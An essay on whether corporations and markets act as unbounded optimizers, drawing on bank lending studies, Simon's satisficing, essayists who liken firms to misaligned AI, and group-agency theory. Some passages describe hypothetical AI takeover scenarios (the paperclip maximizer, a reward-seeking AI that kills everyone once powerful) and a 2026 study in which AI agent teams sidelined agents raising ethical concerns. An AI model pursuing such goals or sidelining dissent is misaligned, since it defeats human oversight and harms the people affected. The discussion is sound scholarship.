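# Markets and corporations as unbounded optimizers built from bounded human roles

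## What it means to call a firm or a market an optimizer

A business firm consists largely of people doing limited jobs for pay. Essayists, political theorists and accelerationist writers (who treat capitalism as a process that escapes human control, and some of whom welcome this) have long claimed that firms, or capitalism as a whole, still pursue profit, growth and capital without limit, even if nobody inside the firm wants that. Some of them add that anyone who fears a runaway artificial intelligence (AI) should look at the corporation, which they consider one already. Critics find firms too muddled and too easily satisfied to fit this description. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so it helps to test those words on a simple example.

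At a bank that lends to small businesses, each employee may have a *bounded role*, meaning a job with a limited task, limited authority and a point at which the work counts as done. A marketer runs the spring campaign until the budget is spent. An underwriter reads a borrower's accounts, judges whether the borrower will repay, approves or rejects the loan and closes the file. A pricing analyst sets the quarter's interest rates. A collections clerk works through a list of late payers until each has paid, agreed a new schedule or been referred to the lawyers. But the bank's lending target has risen from £500 million last year to £600 million this year and £720 million for next year, and nobody has ever set a total at which the bank will have lent enough.

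A firm's work can continue indefinitely even though every task ends, because managers keep issuing new tasks, as many as the target requires. If lending £600 million takes more borrowers than lending £500 million did, managers give the marketer an additional summer campaign and add another underwriter. The underwriter's limits apply to each file but don't restrict how many files the firm can process.

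Real banks divide the work in much this way. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes the small-business unit of one of the largest American commercial banks, where a loan officer interviews the applicant, rates the risk and sits with the branch manager on the committee that decides. After that, a risk department monitors the loan, and the officer has no duty to do so. The officer meets the borrower again on the loan's anniversary, partly to ask whether the business needs more money.

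### Optimizing, and having enough

An *optimizer* is a system whose behaviour reliably pushes some quantity up across many circumstances, whether or not it represents that quantity as a goal. If the bank's lending rose last year because interest rates fell everywhere, that is little evidence that the bank is an optimizer for lending. Suppose instead that the marketer resigns, a rival opens across the street and a flood closes two branches, but lending still ends the year higher because people at the bank hired a replacement, cut rates and moved applications online. Someone who thought of the bank as an optimizer for lending would have predicted that, while someone who had read only the four job descriptions would not. The property comes in degrees, since a bank may recover from a flood but not from a panic among its depositors. It also doesn't require a mind. Natural selection, for example,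 pushes up the number of surviving offspring without representing anything.

An *unbounded objective* is a goal for which more is always better, and the usual example is "more profit". Having such a goal is different from being an optimizer, though people tend to confuse the two. A parish raising money for a church roof may be very good at it, even through setbacks, but it stops when the roof is on. A hopeless gambler wants more money without limit but doesn't optimize anything. The worry about corporations applies only if they both optimize and have an unbounded objective.

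The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme optimizer, the *paperclip maximizer*, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This imagined AI's only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them, starting with the earth and moving on to more and more of space. It bears nobody malice, but it resists anyone who tries to change its goal. People who compare a bank to it mean that the bank would turn everything into loans if it could. In the same paper, Bostrom denies that corporations are superintelligences, which he defines as intellects that vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that corporations are not integrated enough to count as intellects and that they do many things worse than a single person.

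The rival view is that firms *satisfice*, meaning they choose an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon described how this works in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). A decision maker who cannot survey every alternative forms an aspiration, or a level that would be good enough, and searches only until something meets it. Our underwriter does this with every file, checking whether it meets the standard and not whether the applicant is the best borrower in the county.

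Annual targets like the bank's compound, though each one looks like satisficing because, like the £600 million, it is a number that people can reach. A bank that grows by a fifth every year has six times its original loans after ten years and thirty-eight times after twenty, even if no one ever aims beyond the next target. Simon saw that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. He allowed that in the long run these shifting standards might even be equivalent to optimal choice, once one counts the cost of searching.

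In 2006, managers at Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, worked to a "strategic range" of 20 per cent asset growth a year, plus or minus five points. The Birmingham Post reported that they raised their target for profit growth from 15 per cent to 20 after a good half-year. From outside, this could be either the pursuit of an unbounded objective or satisficing during a run of good years. The two would differ if the bank met its annual target early, say by October. Satisficing managers would then ease off until January, while managers with an unbounded objective would go on lending.

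### Where the goal could sit

If the bank has an unbounded objective, it lies outside the four job descriptions. It could be in an instruction from the owners, the board or the chief executive. It could be in the measures and pay that managers use to steer the staff. Or it could be outside the bank, in the way competition selects among lenders.

When a firm is called an optimizer, most people think first of an instruction from the top to maximize profit. The classic statement of that instruction is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), by the economist Milton Friedman, which ran under the headline "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". Friedman added the condition that business keep to open competition without deception or fraud, so his executive maximizes profit while meeting a standard on other things. This combination is common. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford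 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that when machine learning engineers have many measures and no sound way to combine them, they optimize one and set an aspiration level for the rest.

American law backs the instruction to maximize profit less firmly than people often suppose. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) quotes the 1919 ruling in Dodge v. Ford that a corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, but concludes that directors may lawfully weigh employees, customers or the environment if they can justify it by long-term value to the shareholders. If the people at the top do set a firm's objective, they can be held responsible for it. British members of parliament took this view of Northern Rock after its depositors ran on the bank in September 2007. The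 Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* held the directors chiefly responsible for the bank's difficulties and called the business model reckless because it relied too heavily on wholesale funding (money from financial markets rather than ordinary savers).

The underwriter still needs an instruction she can apply, and she can't use "more profit" to decide the file on her desk. According to Simon, managers replace the abstract goal with subgoals that somebody can observe and measure, and divide decisions among specialists. The specialists then come to see the firm in terms of their own subgoal. When Simon and a colleague gave business executives the same written case about a company in trouble, those from sales and accounting mostly found a sales problem, and those from manufacturing found a problem of internal organization.

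Paying employees for meeting a subgoal can make them pursue it harder. Loan officers at the American bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied had drawn a fixed salary for years. From January 2005, managers in the New England division paid about half of them 80 per cent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Compared with officers who stayed on salary, those on the bonus made 31 per cent more new loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 per cent. The borrowers looked no worse on paper than before, and Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers were ignoring "soft" information, which an interviewer can notice but a credit score doesn't record. Managers did not assign officers at random, because assignment depended on which of two old personnel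 computer systems a branch used. But applications and loans in the two groups had looked alike the year before, so the pay formula is a fairly secure explanation.

Those officers still had bounded tasks, since they closed each file and went on to the next. But the formula never stopped awarding points for additional loans, so a job made of bounded tasks can still pay for output without limit. Defaults rose even though the scheme included a Friedman-style constraint, under which an officer lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of approvals unsatisfactory.

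One process that could make firms act as optimizers is *economic selection*, in which some firms grow and are copied while others shrink or fail. Kuipers argues that this Darwinian selection leaves us with corporations that are good at accumulating and protecting wealth. If he is right, a board's intentions hardly matter, because boards with other aims will not last long. But as Simon points out in his lecture, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, which is a much lower bar than maximum profits. How far a firm can fall short of the maximum and still survive depends on how strong its competition is.

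The loan-officer story involves all three. Managers chose the scheme, the formula applied it in the branches, and the managers acted because other lenders in the area had already introduced performance pay. Telling them apart would require changing one and leaving the others alone. Suppose the bank gets a new board that is content with steady lending. If the objective came from the old board's instructions, growth stops. If it came from the pay formula, growth continues until somebody rewrites the formula. If it came from competition, this bank may well stop growing, but a rival takes its customers and lending in the town rises as before. Writers who call the corporation an optimizer differ over which of these they mean, and a remedy for one, such as a better chief executive, may do nothing about another.

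Writers also disagree about what *misaligned* means. It can mean pursuing something other than what the people in charge want, or something other than what the people affected want. Economists who write about banks mostly have the people in charge in mind, as Agarwal and Ben-David do when they discuss loan officers whose incentives conflict with their employer's. Critics of corporations mostly mean the people affected. If every officer of a bank serves the owners faithfully, but the bank earns its money from loans that ruin the borrowers, it is aligned by the economists' standard and badly misaligned by the critics'.

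### How literally to take it

The claim also comes in several strengths. From weakest to strongest:

1. Calling the bank an optimizer is a figure of speech.
2. Each firm is an agent, with goals that it acts on.
3. The market selects among firms as if it had a goal, whatever the firms are.
4. Capital itself is the agent, and firms, owners and workers are its means.

People commit themselves to very little when they use a figure of speech. Someone who says a bank is hungry for borrowers may mean only that its staff call a lot of people.

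Kuipers makes the much stronger claim that the firm is an agent. He starts from a textbook AI definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Even a thermostat meets this definition. His better evidence is that Apple could get rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and the company had been one agent. Kuipers grants that this was also a political fight among senior managers, but he thinks such fights are how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals among neurons settle what a brain does. Political theorists describe the same idea more carefully as a *group agent*, an organized collective that forms and acts on beliefs and goals that can differ from its members'.

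The claim about markets does not depend on agents of any kind. Imagine two banks of equal size whose managers never change their habits. One bank's habits happen to produce growth of 20 per cent a year and the other's produce none. In the first year total lending grows by 10 per cent. After ten years the growing bank holds 86 per cent of all the loans and total lending is growing by 17 per cent a year, though neither bank has changed what it does. An observer who saw only the totals might think that someone was directing the growth. Economists call a related idea *as-if maximization*, behaviour that looks like maximizing although nobody calculates a maximum. The phrase goes back to another essay of Friedman's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that saying people behave as if they maximized concedes that they do not.

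Accelerationists claim that capital itself is the agent. Of the four claims, this is the hardest to state in a way that evidence could count against. Its defenders would need to show that accumulation continues even when every firm, owner and government involved is replaced, and that calling capital an "agent" adds something to that observation. An argument can easily slide between weaker and stronger claims, for example by showing that selection favours profitable banks, which few people would dispute, and then attributing desires to capital.

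### Why it matters for AI

Some people expect AI to be safe if each agent does only bounded work, with a limited task, a budget, a set of permissions and no goal beyond the task. Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of separate services is a well-known version of this idea. The firm is the best-known case of bounded work adding up to something larger. According to AISafety.info, corporations can do things far beyond any one person's ability, as long as the work splits into many human-sized pieces.

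Some early evidence bears on whether limits on the parts carry over to the whole. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents business problems, one of which was to raise a regional bank's market presence and profit margins. Countrywide Financial, an American mortgage lender, had faced a $335 million settlement for solving that problem with discriminatory loans. Across the tasks, teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single agent on the same model on business measures, but worse on ethical ones. In the consultancy tasks, which included the bank problem, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections contributed without raising ethical concerns. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, and the other agents stopped emailing them. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical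 gap nearly closed on the consultancy tasks but stayed as wide as before on a task about recommending news articles.

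## The essayists' case that corporations already behave like misaligned AI

Essayists were comparing corporations to AI years before anyone could hand a bank's problems to a team of AI agents. They thought the companies they already dealt with fit the warnings about a future AI that pursues the wrong goal with great skill. They agree that the corporation is a kind of misaligned AI, but draw quite different conclusions about AI itself.

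### A goal that lies close to human welfare

The shortest version of the argument is Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. (The singularity is the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence escapes human control.) The post starts with a thought experiment about an AI whose designers press a button whenever it gets an answer right. The AI's goal is to get button presses, so it behaves well as long as good answers are the best way to get them. Once it has enough power, it kills everyone and sets up a system that presses the button very fast. The designers wanted it to help people, but nobody knows exactly what that means, so they gave it a goal that approximated it.

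The blogger suspects that profit is a goal of the same sort. Firms that pursue it have on the whole done people a lot of good, but they have also done serious harm, and they are very good at getting what they need. Perhaps profit stayed close to human welfare for a long time without ever being the same thing, and the two have now diverged. The blogger offers little evidence of this divergence beyond the agreement between left and right in America that money has corrupted politics, and admits that such claims are likely to fail under careful scrutiny.

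Still, a goal can stop serving its purpose in this way. A bank that lends more does a town good while the town has sound businesses that nobody will lend to. Once those businesses have all borrowed, the next loans go to people who can't repay, and the same lending target starts to do harm although nobody at the bank has changed their aims. In the thought experiment, though, the AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop, and nobody supposes that the railway companies of the 1840s were waiting to become strong enough to misbehave.

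The post is also vague about where the goal is located. The blogger assumes each firm is dedicated to profit, which puts the objective at the top of the firm, but then writes about capitalism as if it were one big AI.

### An agent without a conscience

Kuipers had made a more careful case the year before. He first argues that a corporation fits the textbook definition of an agent, then tries to show that it is an intelligent one by describing what it knows and how it reasons. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. Some of its reasoning follows fixed procedures. In other cases, one person reaches a decision and suitable colleagues check it against the corporation's goals before anybody acts, much as a bank's lending committee does with a loan officer's recommendation.

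Kuipers counts unions, governments, churches and charities as agents by this test, and treats the for-profit corporation as one type among them. An organization can therefore be an agent without having an unbounded objective, so he needs a separate explanation for the drive to accumulate. He attributes it partly to the board, which interprets the goal of increasing shareholder value, and partly to Darwinian selection among firms. He adds that a corporation has no fixed lifespan, so it can benefit from compound interest for many decades.

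One of Kuipers's supporting arguments fails. He suggests that "shareholder value" really means the corporation's own assets, because the corporation would be in danger if its shareholders sold in large numbers. But when one investor sells a share to another, no money leaves the company. Companies also often return cash to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, which would be odd if their goal were to keep it.

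Kuipers is more persuasive when he argues that corporations can't feel shame or guilt. Shame may eventually change a man who treats his neighbours badly without breaking the law, because he still has to face them. A corporation may treat a fine as a cost of doing business and lobby against laws it finds tiresome. Kuipers doesn't think corporations have to behave this way. He expects that competition may eventually punish irresponsible firms, just as states that kept feudal government fell behind. But this weakens his argument from selection. If competition can favour either grasping or responsible firms, we can't infer from it what firms will pursue until we know which conditions favour each kind.

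Kuipers considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and wants people to focus on corporations instead. He fears that corporations will subjugate people rather than drive them extinct, and points out that dairy cows aren't facing extinction either. He tentatively proposes making sure that a corporation uses the moral sense of its human members rather than overruling it for profit. He also imagines a financial corporation with no workers or shareholders, which would have no human conscience to draw on.

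### Slow AI

The popular phrase "slow AI" comes from the British science fiction writer Charles Stross, who first compared corporations to aliens. In 2010 he wrote that the world now serves "non-human entities with non-human goals", as if after an alien invasion. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) set this beside a passage from the economist Paul Krugman, who saw greedy individuals, not hive minds, at work in the financial crisis. In his view, they used firms such as Lehman Brothers and AIG to enrich themselves and often brought the firms down in the process. This is a serious difficulty for Stross, since a firm that its own managers can destroy for personal gain is not much of an agent. Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked Stross's argument but thought that it was really about capitalism and that Marx had already made it.

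By December 2017, when he spoke at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross was calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs". In the text of the talk, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), he starts from the way companies treat people as spare parts, keeping each employee only while that person can do the assigned tasks. A company can even drop its chief, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein's had just done. Stross infers that the company is a *superorganism*, a whole whose parts work for its survival and growth, as ants do for a colony. The Weinstein example supports the claim that a company can discard any of its people, but not the claim that they keep it alive, because his company filed for bankruptcy three months after the talk.

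Stross's slow AIs have different stated goals, since one makes electric cars and another brews beer, but they all need revenue, and a company that fails to earn it goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for this tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as money or power. Stross therefore argues that revenue is a paperclip-maximizer goal shared by every corporation, as vital to it as breathing is to a mammal.

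Stross's comparison of money to air weakens his case that firms maximize revenue. Once a mammal has enough air, it turns to other things rather than trying to breathe as much as possible. If a firm needs money in the same way, it should satisfice on revenue and spend its effort on making cars or beer. To explain why it would maximize instead, Stross needs some pressure that keeps raising the amount that counts as enough.

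Investors might supply that pressure. An interviewee in Salon (2026) argues that firms have a good material reason to want endless growth, because a share is a claim on future earnings and investors mark it down steeply when growth stops. For example, investors who want a 10 per cent return will pay £10 for a share that pays £1 a year for ever, but £25 for one whose payment starts at £1 and rises by 6 per cent every year. A company priced for that growth can lose 60 per cent of its value if it stops growing, even if it keeps all its customers. On this account, the objective comes from the capital market, and the pressure is strongest on companies whose share prices already include years of expected growth.

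Stross is also unsure which quantity the corporation maximizes. He calls Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, then says both are designed to maximize shareholder returns, and finally settles on revenue. These quantities can conflict. For example, he describes Uber subsidizing its drivers to put rivals out of business, which buys revenue at the expense of profit. If an observer can switch between quantities after the fact, almost any company will look like an optimizer for something.

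He concedes part of the claim. He says the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, but becomes part of what he calls a maximizing ecosystem when one includes the oil companies, road builders and insurers. That ecosystem kills about 1.25 million people a year on the roads as a side effect of selling cars. Nobody runs it, so his argument now places the objective in the relations between industries rather than in the firm. He also grants that real corporations have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

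Stross also said in his talk that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s but less than 20 by the time he spoke, largely because companies absorb one another. Companies also leave the index when they shrink, so the figure doesn't strictly measure how long they survive. But if it is even roughly right, few firms get the decades of compound interest that worry Kuipers. The owners' wealth, or the market as a whole, is more likely to keep growing for a century than any one corporation.

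Stross uses the history of corporations as a guide to how AI will behave, and he expects regulators to struggle with both. Laws have made cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate, and they are slow. The European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, about fifteen years after it would have been useful. He expects the law to do even worse with software that changes faster than companies do.

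His more specific predictions require only that companies use AI for what they already do, not that corporations themselves be AIs. An advertising company wants attention, and each person has only 168 hours of it a week, so the company learns what holds each person's attention and will use machine learning to do this better. From this he predicts propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video and apps tuned to be addictive.

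Stross returned to the subject in a lecture for the University of Edinburgh's *Automating our future* conference (2019). His best example appears in an extract in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). No single engineer could design a Boeing 787, which has about six million parts, but Boeing and its suppliers design, build and maintain them. He compares the company to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Stross thinks Boeing works like a rule-based AI system with the drives of a living thing, feeding on revenue and invading new niches, though he doesn't think it has a mind as such.

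The 787 is very good evidence that an organization can do what none of its members can, but much weaker evidence about an organization's drives. An airliner is a bounded project with a specification, and the design work ends when regulators certify it. The process that fits six million parts together isn't what makes Boeing want to sell more airliners every year. Stross's own conclusion, in a passage posted from his blog, Charlie's Diary, doesn't depend on an unbounded objective either. He fears opaque software that turns people down with no possibility of appeal.

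### The fear of AI as projection

Halfway through writing the Leipzig talk, Stross came across an essay that Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, had just published in BuzzFeed. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that becomes so good at picking strawberries that it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had always found such stories odd. The AI is supposed to be smarter than any human, but it lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether something is really a good idea, as nearly every adult has done.

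Ted Chiang writes that machines without insight already exist and that we call them corporations. The people in charge of a corporation presumably have insight, he argues, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and teaches them to let the market decide what "good" means. The same point applies to employees with less authority. An underwriter at a bank may think that a town has borrowed enough, but she has nowhere to record that judgment.

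So for Chiang, the objective comes from the market. His remedy is for companies to "wake up" and see that market share isn't everything, which he says they can do without abandoning capitalism. This remedy fits poorly with his diagnosis, because if the market punishes insight, a company that wakes up will lose ground to competitors that don't. The remedy works only if executives have more freedom than his diagnosis allows.

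Chiang then explains why technologists fear AI. Billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates, he argues, assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. He accuses them of projection, saying they have made "a devil in their own image". He doesn't accuse them of lying, because if the warnings were a ploy to distract the public, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be giving the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg is complacent about AI. But he denies that sincere fears must reflect a real threat. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) credits Stross with the same argument, although Stross's text has little more than a remark that Musk's alarm is "mirror-blind".

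An explanation like this can undermine a belief only if the belief has no better support. A man who fears burglars because he used to be one may still be right to worry if his lock is broken. Chiang thinks the better support is missing here, because superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems.

### Whether the resemblance counts against the risk

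The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts most of the comparison. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and he counts corporations and future AIs among these non-human optimizers. He warns against pushing the likeness too far (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has listed many differences), but he thinks one similarity is important. Facebook can be said to know that people value friendships away from the screen, because the people who make up the company know it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

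This also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight. An AI could fully understand that strawberry fields are bad for everyone and keep planting them, because understanding what people value is different from caring about it.

Alexander rejects the inference from "corporations are like this" to "so AI won't be". He compares it to arguing that fusion power stations are impossible because the stars are the real fusion power stations. If two things share a mechanism, the existence of one is a reason to take the other more seriously.

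Alexander is suspicious of the charge of projection. He gives the example of a patient who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she must unconsciously hate them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also argues that resemblances are too easy to find, and he parodies the method by claiming that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up university money that should go to the humanities.

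Alexander also says Chiang has the history wrong. The worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking backed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up. A theory about the minds of tycoons can't explain why an Oxford philosopher invented the paperclip maximizer. Finally, Alexander asks how Chiang's reasoning differs from dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities warn about it and Hollywood has a harassment problem. The cases do differ, but in a way that helps Alexander, since he and Chiang agree that corporations and dangerous AIs would share a mechanism, while harassment and carbon dioxide share none.

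Several commenters on Slate Star Codex thought Scott Alexander had missed the point of Chiang's essay. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the billionaires' fear of AI to get readers to look at it. One summarized the argument as "capitalism is dangerous for the reasons tech billionaires think AI is", which is no argument against AI being dangerous. This is a fair account of half the essay. Chiang's complaints about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon would stand whatever AI turned out to be like. But he also wrote that the doomsayers' fears don't reflect a real threat, which is a claim about AI that the commenters' defense doesn't cover.

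His remark that superintelligence might take any form doesn't save his case either, because, as another commenter noted, it gives no reason to think that most of those forms are safe. Even the mathematician is more dangerous than it sounds, since one with the goal of producing ever more proofs would have as much use for the Earth's matter as the strawberry picker would.

The direct argument for AI risk doesn't depend on Silicon Valley psychology. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that AI far above it will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would then be lethal. Anyone who rejects this argument has to dispute one of its steps. Chiang later tried something similar, arguing that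 an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Unlike the comparison with corporations, this objection could count against the risk, although an AI can have the wrong goal without improving itself endlessly.

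The comparison offers one kind of reassurance, which is closer to Stross's view than to Chiang's. If corporations are misaligned optimizers, people have lived with them for centuries and have regulated some of them, for example by making carmakers install seat belts. How reassuring this is depends on whether the same controls would work on an optimizer that acts faster than a legislature and doesn't need human staff.

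### Restating the claim in 2026

Recent versions of the argument rely less on psychology. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders quote Chiang's 2021 remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. They then distinguish technological problems, such as an AI mixing up facts, from problems of incentives, such as who pays for its electricity. They imagine an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient. With the same software, managers could instead give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

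The distinction between technological and economic problems is less clear than the essayists suggest. They class AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please. A reader who commented under the essay made the opposite objection, arguing that cheap hacking skill, and perhaps soon help with bioweapons, is dangerous whoever has it. The reader therefore saw the capability itself as the problem, one that a better economic system wouldn't remove.

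Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), by Nick Couldry, makes the case in its older, more combative form. People at the top AI firms say their models are running out of control, and Couldry sees behind this a problem the industry finds harder to admit, a predatory computing power driven solely by profit. The title makes the two dangers sound like alternatives. A Slate Star Codex commenter had already connected them better in 2018, by pointing out that corporations that put money first are the most likely builders of a dangerous AI. This gives people who worry about AI a reason to care what corporations pursue, even if a corporation were nothing like an AI.

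## The political theorists' case that states and corporations are agents

The essayists argued mostly from resemblances between companies and an imagined AI. Political theorists have an older version of the claim and have tried to work out exactly what a group of people needs to count as an agent.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as a machine with people for parts. He asked why we shouldn't say that automata, which move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, have an artificial life. He wrote that people use the same art to make a state, "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", to protect them. As Runciman (2023) explains in *The Handover*, Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and wanted a machine that would keep running whoever was in charge. He preferred monarchy and knew that a monarch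 might be an idiot, but he thought an idiot on the throne was better than an endless violent quarrel over who should rule.

Runciman extends the idea to corporations, arguing that they and modern states are artificial agents that outlast the people in them and act on a scale no individual can. The Roman Empire and the Catholic Church were also powerful and long-lived, but in the modern world, ways of organizing people have become much easier to copy from one place to another. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet both prosper with similar institutions. Runciman thinks the spread of these institutions helped bring about explosive economic growth and more than double life expectancy, a change in the human condition he calls the First Singularity. AI may bring a second, but it will arrive in a world that states and corporations still dominate, and they will compete to control it.

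Smith's review of the book, *Cyborgs Old & New*, describes Runciman's states and corporations as two earlier "artificial intelligences". Runciman, however, disagrees with the historian George Dyson, who had read *Leviathan* as describing a distributed intelligence, rather like a neural network. Runciman replies that Hobbes never gave the state any intelligence of its own and thought groups were usually stupider than their members. The state's advantage is that it can do more than its members can. Runciman's claim is therefore compatible with Bostrom's denial that corporations are superintelligences, since a machine can have little intelligence and still be very powerful.

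Runciman still needs a test to show that a bank is an agent and the alphabet isn't. The success of the modern corporation doesn't prove that it is an agent, since the alphabet also spread across the world and works for people who have nothing else in common.

### Telling an agent from a crowd

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the best-known one. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions:

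1. An agent has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

The small-business bank described at the beginning could meet all three. Its managers keep an official set of figures on loans and defaults, which they use to make decisions, whatever any one employee privately believes. They have a lending target of £600 million. When the figures fall short of the target, they hire another underwriter or cut rates.

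In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) requires an agent to pursue its goals flexibly across widely varying circumstances. This excludes a sunflower, which seems to pursue a goal when it turns to follow the sun but adjusts only to the sun's angle. His example of an agent is a robot that stands fallen bottles upright. It has to detect each bottle and adjust to its size, shape and distance, and it still counts as an agent if it sometimes knocks one off the table.

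Pettit tests whether a group is an agent by asking whether its organization determines what it would do in new situations. Suppose some strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child whom none of them could rescue alone. They have acted together, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent, because nothing about how they are organized determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have chosen. A corporation, a church or a club has procedures for making plans, so there is usually an answer to how it would act in a situation it hasn't met yet, and that answer should survive a change of staff. List draws the line in a similar place. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also workers on strike,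 who share an aim but in his view remain separate agents.

Pettit also explains how human group agents differ from ant colonies, a difference that Stross's talk of superorganisms blurs. A colony pursues food and safety much as a single animal does, but its ants have no discretion over their parts, whereas a human group depends on its members going along with theirs. They need only do so intentionally in a weak sense, as a mountaineer endangers her health when she knows the danger and regrets it but climbs anyway. An employee can contribute to a firm's goals in the same way. The underwriter may care only about her wages and about judging each file properly, but she knows that her approvals add to the bank's lending. Pettit also counts workers who had no decent alternative, including those who take a job because they would otherwise starve.

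This describes well how someone in a bounded role can serve an objective she doesn't share. It also means that a firm, unlike an ant colony, depends on a kind of consent, even if people sometimes give that consent under duress.

### A board that overrules its members

Pettit first suggests that the members go along with a single spokesperson, an idea he takes from Hobbes. Hobbes thought that a company of merchants or a whole commonwealth could become an agent by authorizing one person to speak for it. The members then act on whatever purposes and beliefs that person announces. But Pettit concedes that this may be just one powerful individual with many helpers rather than a group agent, as one might say of a company whose founder decides everything.

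Hobbes's other answer was majority vote, which fails for a less obvious reason. Suppose three directors of a manufacturing company have to decide whether to recall a product with a suspected fault. They all accept the company's policy, which requires a recall if and only if the product is defective and the defect is serious. Director C thinks the fault doesn't exist but would be serious if it did.

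| | Is it defective? | Is the defect serious? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority holds both that the product has a serious defect and that the company shouldn't recall it, a combination the company's own policy forbids. Pettit calls this inconsistency the *discursive dilemma* and notes in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that it generalizes a paradox legal scholars had found in courts, where judges may vote one way on the issues in a case and the other way on the verdict.

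The directors could agree to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The company would then recall the product, although two of the three directors oppose a recall. If they instead voted only on the recall, the product would stay on sale. But if a regulator asked why, the board would have to say that the product isn't defective or that the defect isn't serious, and a majority of directors rejects each of those statements.

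Pettit suggests a more flexible method, in which the directors vote on each question in turn and check the result against their earlier votes. If votes conflict, they discuss which one to give up. If they are reluctant to reopen old decisions, the order of voting can greatly affect the outcome. Directors who settle both premises first will order the recall. If they vote on the defect and then on the recall, they have to conclude that the defect isn't serious, even though two of them think it is. Whoever sets the agenda may therefore have more influence than a single director's vote provides.

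The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, under fairly modest conditions, a similar difficulty affects nearly any procedure that settles the group's view on each question using only the members' views on that question. The problem also isn't especially rare. If each director's opinion on each premise were as random as a coin toss, the three directors' opinions could combine in 64 equally likely ways, and six of these (about 9 per cent) would produce the conflict in the table. Real directors discuss things before they vote, so the true figure could be quite different.

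An extra premise can make the result more extreme. Suppose a bank's policy is to launch a new type of loan if it is lawful, affordable for borrowers and profitable. One director doubts that it is lawful, another that borrowers can afford it and a third that it will make money, but each is satisfied on the other two points. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the bank launches the loan, although all three directors think it shouldn't. List mentions that a group may hold a view that none of its members shares.

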